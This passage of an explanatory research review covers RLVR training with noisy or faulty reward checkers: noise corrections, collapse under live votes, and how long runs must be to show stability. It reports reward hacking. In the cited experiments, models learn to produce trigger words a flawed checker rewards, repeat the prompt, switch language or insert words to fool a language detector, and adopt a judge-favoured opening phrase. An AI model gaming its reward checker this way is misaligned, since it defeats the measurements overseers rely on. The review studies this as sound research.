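Real checkers make mistakes even though they are fixed. A *false positive* rewards a wrong answer, and a *false negative* rejects a right one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) added such mistakes on purpose in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. In their main setting, the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho_1 = 0.2$, so $J = 1 - 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.7$. They trained four models with GRPO on DeepScaleR and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks.

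They also propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde R$ with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

which turns a reward of 1 into 1.286 and a reward of 0 into −0.143. A correct answer then earns $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one earns $0.1 \times 1.286 - 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0$, exactly as with a perfect checker.

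The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho_1$. It gives an accepted rollout a weight of $\rho_1 = 0.2$ and a rejected one a weight of $\rho_1 - 1 = -0.8$. A correct answer's average weight is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and a wrong answer's is $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$, so on average the model learns by avoiding wrong answers. Both corrections have to come after GRPO's usual normalisation. If the backward correction came first, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would cancel it completely.

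Cai and colleagues report that both corrections brought results close to those from training with a perfect checker. In a harder test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the checker accepted 20 percent of wrong answers regardless of format, but it rejected 5 percent of correct answers in low-risk formats and 45 percent in high-risk ones, such as decimals or answers without a box.

| Training | Average accuracy on six benchmarks (%) |
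|---|---|
| None | 20.3 |
| Uncorrected rewards | 17.6 |
| Backward correction | 31.2 |
| Forward correction | 31.9 |

Here $J$ is 0.75 for low-risk formats and 0.35 for high-risk ones. Both are positive, so the simple theory predicts slower improvement, and it's unclear why accuracy instead fell below its starting level. The table does show that the target alone doesn't determine the outcome. All three training runs had the same pattern of errors, but changing the update rule turned a loss of 2.7 points into a gain of 11.6.

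Other experiments with random errors mostly found a smaller loss. In results collected by *Checking the Checkers*, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards flipped on 40 percent of the questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent without flips. With 50 percent flipped, where $J$ is 0, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent flipped, although $J$ was 0.4. The amount of noise a model can tolerate therefore depends on the model as well as the checker.

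The kind of mistake a checker makes also matters. Rad and colleagues compared two checkers for programming problems, both with $J = 0.3$. The one that made mostly false negatives led to a score of 16.0, and the one that made mostly false positives led to 14.6. A correct checker led to 20.8.

### Errors that the model can exploit

A model can learn to cause a checker's errors only if they depend on what the model writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared errors of this kind with random ones on sums such as $332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756$. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four rollouts for each of 64 new problems per step. Every checker rewarded correct answers except where its planted fault applied, and none changed during training. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems with one attempt each.

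| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
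| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered the models' scores by 1.5 to 13.5 points. The two checkers with trigger words made few mistakes at first, but they did far more damage because the models learned to produce the triggers.

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", a model could add it and otherwise solve the problem as before. Once nearly all rollouts contained the word and earned the reward, there was little left to learn from, and accuracy stalled. When the word was "python", the models began writing Python-like code and inventing its output, which badly hurt their accuracy. In one example, the result is −33.054 instead of 79.637. Shao and colleagues had also rewarded "python", but accuracy rose on the Qwen2.5-Math models because they are good at predicting what their code would print.

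Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of rollouts that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage that a correct checker would give each of them. A negative value means that rollouts with the trigger tend to be worse than average. They then used a variety of three-word phrases as triggers for OLMo3-7B, one per run. The table shows four of them.

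| Trigger | Rollouts containing it before training (%) | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | 0.27 | 68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | 0.21 | 72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 2 |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but the rarer one did no harm, and the model solved the problems without it. The more common one comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering.

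The starting value of $J$ would not have predicted this. OLMo3-7B solved about 16 percent of the problems before training. Even if "reason step by" appeared only in wrong rollouts, the checker would have accepted 15 percent of wrong answers, for a $J$ of 0.85. The same model reached 89.7 percent when trained with a checker that accepts a random 20 percent of wrong answers, which has a lower $J$ of 0.8.

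The sharpening formula doesn't predict the collapse either. It increases the weight of every rewarded answer by the same factor, so the correct answers and the ones with the trigger would end up at roughly 56 and 44 percent. Accuracy instead fell to 2 percent, presumably because repeating the prompt is a single habit that earns the reward on every problem, while earning it with a correct answer requires getting the arithmetic right each time. Under a live vote, answering 1 to everything is also a single habit that can earn the reward on every problem.

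As the model adopts the trigger, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts approaches 100 percent and $J$ approaches 0. This happens even though the checker stays the same, because $J$ also depends on which answers the model gives. A fixed target can therefore become uninformative during training, much as a live vote does.

Models can also improve despite a faulty checker. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Once the checker accepted their answers, both models improved at arithmetic, though more slowly than with a correct checker.

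Using a correct checker on one step in ten was enough to delay a run that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse took a correct checker on every second step. In most cases the models still produced the trigger. The faulty checker then accepted everything and produced no updates, so the models learned only from the correct checker.

These faults are artificial, but models find similar ones in real checkers. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which a language-model judge favoured stock opening phrases, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Cai and colleagues found that training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a judge lowered its average accuracy from 12.6 to 8.7 percent, whereas training it with a rule-based checker raised it to 15.9 percent.

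Even with a correct answer key, a model that guesses on two-option questions earns the reward half the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2-7B on two-option questions and tested it on questions with ten. Accuracy was 47.0 percent when the wrong option in training was the one the model most often chose, and 39.9 percent when it was the easiest to rule out. A random wrong option gave 46.7 percent, so the harm came mainly from wrong options that made reasoning unnecessary.

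### Clipping, drift penalties, learning rates and fresh samples

Several other parts of the recipe could also keep training stable.

Some direct evidence suggests that clipping helps when rewards are poor. Under random rewards, a distilled Llama model's gradients exploded without the clip, while training with it stayed stable. El Mansouri and colleagues trained models on randomly flipped rewards without a clip, and the models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. *Checking the Checkers* reports that restoring the clip in a short test recovered about 6 points. The clip seems less important when rewards are correct. *DeepSeekMath* took one step per batch, which made its clip inactive, and the correct-label runs by Shafayat and colleagues appear to have done the same.

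The drift penalty did not stop training on live votes from collapsing, and its weight was so low that it could hardly have done so. If the trained model gives an answer $10^{40}$ times as often as the base model does, a weight of 0.001 takes only about $0.001 \times \ln 10^{40} \approx 0.09$ off the reward. Going from half of the rollouts agreeing to all of them raises the average reward by 0.5. Shafayat and colleagues saw the drift jump at the collapse, but the penalty was too small to reverse it. A stronger penalty might work better, although He and colleagues found that tuning it changed only the timing of the collapse.

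With a fixed label, the penalty seems unnecessary. Wang and colleagues removed it from their one-problem runs with little effect, and Shao and colleagues never used it. The penalty can do harm when the checker is noisy. Under the sharpening formula, a lower $J$ makes the model settle at a lower accuracy, and longer training doesn't close the gap.

A small learning rate mainly delays drift, and the length of the delay depends on the cause. If each update is a fifth as large, a model on a random walk needs 25 times as many updates to drift equally far, while a model that a live vote keeps pushing in the same direction needs only five times as many. A small learning rate should therefore protect better against random rewards than against votes that reinforce themselves.

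The evidence on learning rates is indirect. Training on live votes collapsed at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while Egashira and colleagues trained with a correct checker at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for 500 steps without trouble. However, they used a different optimiser and much simpler problems. They also say the noise corrections of Cai and colleagues effectively change the learning rate. If so, some of the corrections' benefit may come from the size of the updates.

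Sampling fresh rollouts from the current model can help or hurt training, depending on how they are scored. Any new mistake soon appears among the rollouts, and a correct checker penalises it. With live votes, the mistake enters the vote instead. With a faulty checker, the model can produce outputs that exploit the fault, and training then makes them more frequent. All of the collapsing runs described here also used fresh samples, so fresh sampling alone can't explain RLVR's stability.

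### Which runs lasted long enough

A run is evidence of stability only if it continues past the point where a comparable unstable run fails. Many of the runs in this debate are too short to meet that standard. The table lists rollouts as well as steps because batch sizes differ so much.

| Run | Target | Steps | Rollouts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one problem | Correct label | 2,000 | 2 million | Still rising after step 500 |
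| Egashira and colleagues, sums | Correct labels | 500 | 128,000 | Reached 86 to 94 percent |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | Live votes | 1,200 | 614,000 | Peaked at steps 400–600, then collapsed |
| Shafayat and colleagues, MATH | Live votes | Over 1,500 | Over 768,000 | Matched correct labels, then collapsed |
| Shafayat and colleagues, easiest third of DAPO | Live votes | 1,090 | 558,000 | No collapse |
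| Shao and colleagues, DeepScaleR | Random | 300 | 307,000 | Rose and held |
| *Probe with Participation Trophies* | Random | 500 | 2,000 | Often rose and fell back |

On MATH, live votes did as well as correct labels before training collapsed, which happened only after more than two passes through the 12,000 problems, or about 1,500 steps. A run stopped after one pass would have made live votes look stable on this dataset.

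Shao and colleagues stopped their random-reward runs at step 300, before the step at which the live-vote run on DAPO peaked, so a live-vote run of that length would have looked stable too. The comparison is less clear if we count updates, because the random-reward runs made 2,400, while the live-vote run had made only 400 to 600 by its peak. Still, 300 steps can't show that random rewards keep accuracy stable the way correct labels do. Clay and colleagues' random-reward run on mixed prompts didn't collapse until around step 400.

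The run on easy problems lasted longer, but the model may have learned little for much of that time. Shafayat and colleagues found that the reward quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there, which means the rollouts mostly agreed and there was little left to reinforce. Qwen3-14B-Base also avoided collapse on the same easy problems. Accuracy can evidently stay stable either because the target keeps correcting the model or because the target has almost stopped changing it, and a flat accuracy curve doesn't distinguish between the two.

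Training with correct labels has been the most stable in long runs, but some measures of performance can still decline. In Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, pass@256 on the test problems fell late in training while pass@1 was still rising.
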